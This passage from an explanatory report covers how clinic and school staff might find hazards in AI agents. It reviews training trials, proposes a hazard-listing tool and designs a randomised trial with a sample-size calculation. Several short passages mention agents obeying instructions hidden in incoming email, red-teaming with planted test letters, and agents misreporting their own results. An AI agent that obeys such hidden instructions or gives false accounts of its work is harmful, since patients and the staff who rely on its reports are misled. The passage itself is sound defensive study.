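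In the first trial, 336 trainees attended a workshop and then diagnosed the 30 cases. The researchers randomly decided who had the AI's help in the workshop and who had it during the diagnoses.

| AI available | Correct diagnoses | Share of cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 79% |
| Only in the workshop | 71% | 75% |
| Only during diagnosis | 76% | 71% |
| Both times | 81% | 83% |

Trainees who had used the AI in the workshop were more accurate afterwards without it, so they had learned something. But those who had it only during diagnosis missed more cancers than trainees who never had it. Their overall accuracy was still higher because they raised fewer false alarms. In hazard identification, fewer false alarms would usually not make up for more missed hazards. The other two rows showed no statistically significant difference in cancers found compared with no AI.

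The second trial, with 240 other trainees, tested whether people learn while using the AI on the job. One group had the AI for the first 15 cases only. On the last 15, this group diagnosed 88% correctly, compared with 78% for trainees who had never had the AI, and also found more of the cancers.

He and colleagues then calculated how well groups of three would do by majority vote in the first trial. Groups that had never used the AI fell 5.1 percentage points short of what they would have achieved if their errors had been independent. The shortfall was 6.4 points for groups that had the AI only in the workshop and 2.3 points for those that had it only during diagnosis. Learning from the same annotated examples seems to have made trainees' mistakes more alike. If every clinic trained its staff with the same assistant, comparing lists between clinics might become less useful for the same reason.

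These trials had more encouraging results than the one with ChatGPT, and the task may explain the difference. The scan stayed on the screen, the AI pointed to the relevant part of it, and the trainees still had to make a diagnosis, with prize money for the best performers. A chatbot, by contrast, can supply a finished hazard list that staff copy without looking at the process. He and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly and say that generative AI needs separate tests.

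A hazard tool could work like the scans, showing the user a step, asking for an answer, and only then revealing a hazard and the feature of the step that creates it. After several examples, the receptionist might start asking, for every new step, who can send text to the agent. The Farsight experiment gives some evidence that what users learn can last, though only among Google employees.

### Matching the tool to the failures

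Five failures recur in the research on identifying hazards, and a tool could address each of them. Most of its parts already exist, though they are usually designed for engineers or hospital specialists.

| Failure | What the tool would do | Does it exist? | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lack technical knowledge | Ask questions based on incidents and supplier disclosures | Yes, for developers and radiotherapy staff | For the number of harms people name, but not for deployers' recall |
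| The drawing is too narrow | Require entries for the supplier, model updates and other agents | In parts | Not against an ordinary drawing |
| Staff think their list is complete | Compare two independent lists and estimate what remains | The calculation and matching software exist | Not for its effect on confidence |
| Groups lose ideas | Collect individual lists before showing any of them | Yes, an ordinary online form can do it | Thoroughly for ideas in general, hardly at all for hazards |
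| The agent changes after launch | Keep logs, rerun trials and reopen the analysis | Yes, mostly for specialists | Parts of it in simulations, but not with deployers |

**Technical knowledge.** A good prompt gives staff one fact about AI to apply to one step. At step 1, staff might read that agents sometimes obey instructions hidden in a message, then work out who can write to the inbox and what the agent could do if it obeyed them.

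The toolkit by Sarchosoglou and colleagues shows how to organise the facts. They combined ten earlier analyses, reduced 728 possible failures to 419 and sorted them by treatment step. Users contributed 14 more, several of them new. In *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, Renu (2025) tried giving a chatbot American vehicle recall records to work from. A database for AI agents could sort incidents by what the agent does, such as reading outsiders' messages or changing records. The tool should display the original incident report, because a language model may invent details when retelling it.

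Farsight and RiskRAG already match incidents to a planned use, but the experiments on them didn't measure what share of a system's listed hazards was identified. Supplier disclosures are a weaker source because many suppliers publish little. A tool can at least send every supplier the same questions and record each refusal to answer as an unresolved hazard.

**Scope.** The slots in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* could make omissions harder, because the manager could not finish the drawing without entering who can change the model, how the clinic would learn of a change, and which other agents might contact this one. Hong and colleagues have shown that treating a model update as a control action leads to useful questions. But compulsory slots also encourage people to type "not applicable", so the tool should ask for a reason and show it to a second person.

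**False confidence.** Two groups could analyse the agent separately, and the tool could use capture-recapture to estimate, from the overlap between their lists, how many hazards both had missed. As in the warfarin study, the estimate would depend heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose each group lists 20 hazards and ten are the same. The simple formula gives a total of 40. If the software recognises only five of the matches because the groups used different words, the total becomes 80. This is a realistic worry because, in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the match rate for most kinds of entry was 43 to 61 percentage points lower with software that compared words than with software that compared meanings. A person should confirm the matches, and the tool should present the result as a minimum, because both groups may lack the same technical knowledge. A second list from a language model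 can help find hazards, but if both lists came from similar models, that similarity would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

**Group losses.** The tool should hide the model's list and colleagues' lists until everyone has submitted their own. This function is the easiest to build and has the strongest evidence behind it.

**Changes after launch.** The clinic could test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the system where it handles invented patients and cannot affect real ones. Staff could prepare 50 letters with known correct outcomes and run them before launch and after every model update. They would check the bookings against the letters rather than rely on the agent's own report. Fifty letters will catch common failures but may miss rare ones. If the agent mishandles one letter in 100 at random, a test of 50 letters has a 39% chance of including an error, and a 95% chance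 requires about 300 letters.

Clinic staff may need help choosing the test letters. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, each team included at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The teams tried realistic requests on invented medical notes and avoided the artificial commands an attacker might use. A day of the same work could give a clinic its test letters, plus a few with hidden instructions, since an agent that reads outside email will also receive messages from attackers. Li and colleagues propose "security flight simulators" in which users practise recognising a compromised agent, and the sandbox could be used for this too.

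### The missing trial

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work with AI in different arrangements. Deployers need a separate trial, with participants who run clinics, schools or council offices and have no training in machine learning.

Each team would have three colleagues, who would analyse an agent suited to their kind of organisation. Teams from clinics would receive the referral agent in a sandbox, with its documentation and a set of invented patients. The researchers would plant perhaps 12 hazards in it and confirm that each can occur. Some would take technical knowledge to spot, such as a daily list that omits letters the agent cannot open, and others would take domain knowledge, such as a family of four with one phone number. A panel of AI specialists and experienced clinic staff would separately list further hazards. The researchers should report recall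 separately for planted and expert-listed hazards, since the planted ones are certain but artificial, while the expert-listed ones are more natural but open to dispute.

Within each sector, the researchers would assign teams at random to one of four arms:

| Arm | What the team receives |
|---|---|
| No aid | The documentation, the sandbox and four hours |
| Technique | The same, plus a short written guide to SWIFT and the four types of unsafe control action |
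| Facilitator | The same guide, plus a trained leader who does not know AI |
| Tool | The same guide, built into software with the functions described above |

Each method gets the same amount of time because a longer session could make a method look better than it is. Three people working for four hours is 12 person-hours, close to the average for the analyses in the Finnish children's department. The trial needs many facilitators, each leading only a few teams, or the result may reflect one facilitator's talent.

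Two scorers would match each team's entries to the reference list without knowing which arm the team was in. The main outcome would be recall. The researchers would also report precision, recall for technical and domain hazards separately, and whether the team found the most severe hazards. Each team would estimate its own recall before seeing the answers, to test whether a tool makes people overconfident.

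The number of teams depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Beginners with STRIDE had an average recall of 0.36, and the standard deviation (the typical spread between teams) was about 0.25. Suppose the aim is to detect a rise to 0.50. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of teams in each arm:

n = 2 × σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect, 0.14. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So:

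n = 2 × 0.0625 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0196 = 50

Four arms need about 200 teams, or 600 people. This estimate relies on a standard deviation that is uncertain because it comes from only ten teams. Comparing each of the three aids with no aid, while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, requires a simple correction that raises the number from about 50 teams per arm to about 67. Detecting a difference as small as 0.07 between the tool and the technique would take about 200 teams in each of those two arms. If money is limited, a first trial could drop the facilitator and test whether the tool beats no aid.

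Two follow-ups would be worth doing. A month later, every team could analyse a different agent without help, to see whether the tool had taught its users anything or left them dependent on it. During that month, the researchers could also change the model behind the first agent to bring back a fault that the earlier version did not have, and record which teams notice.
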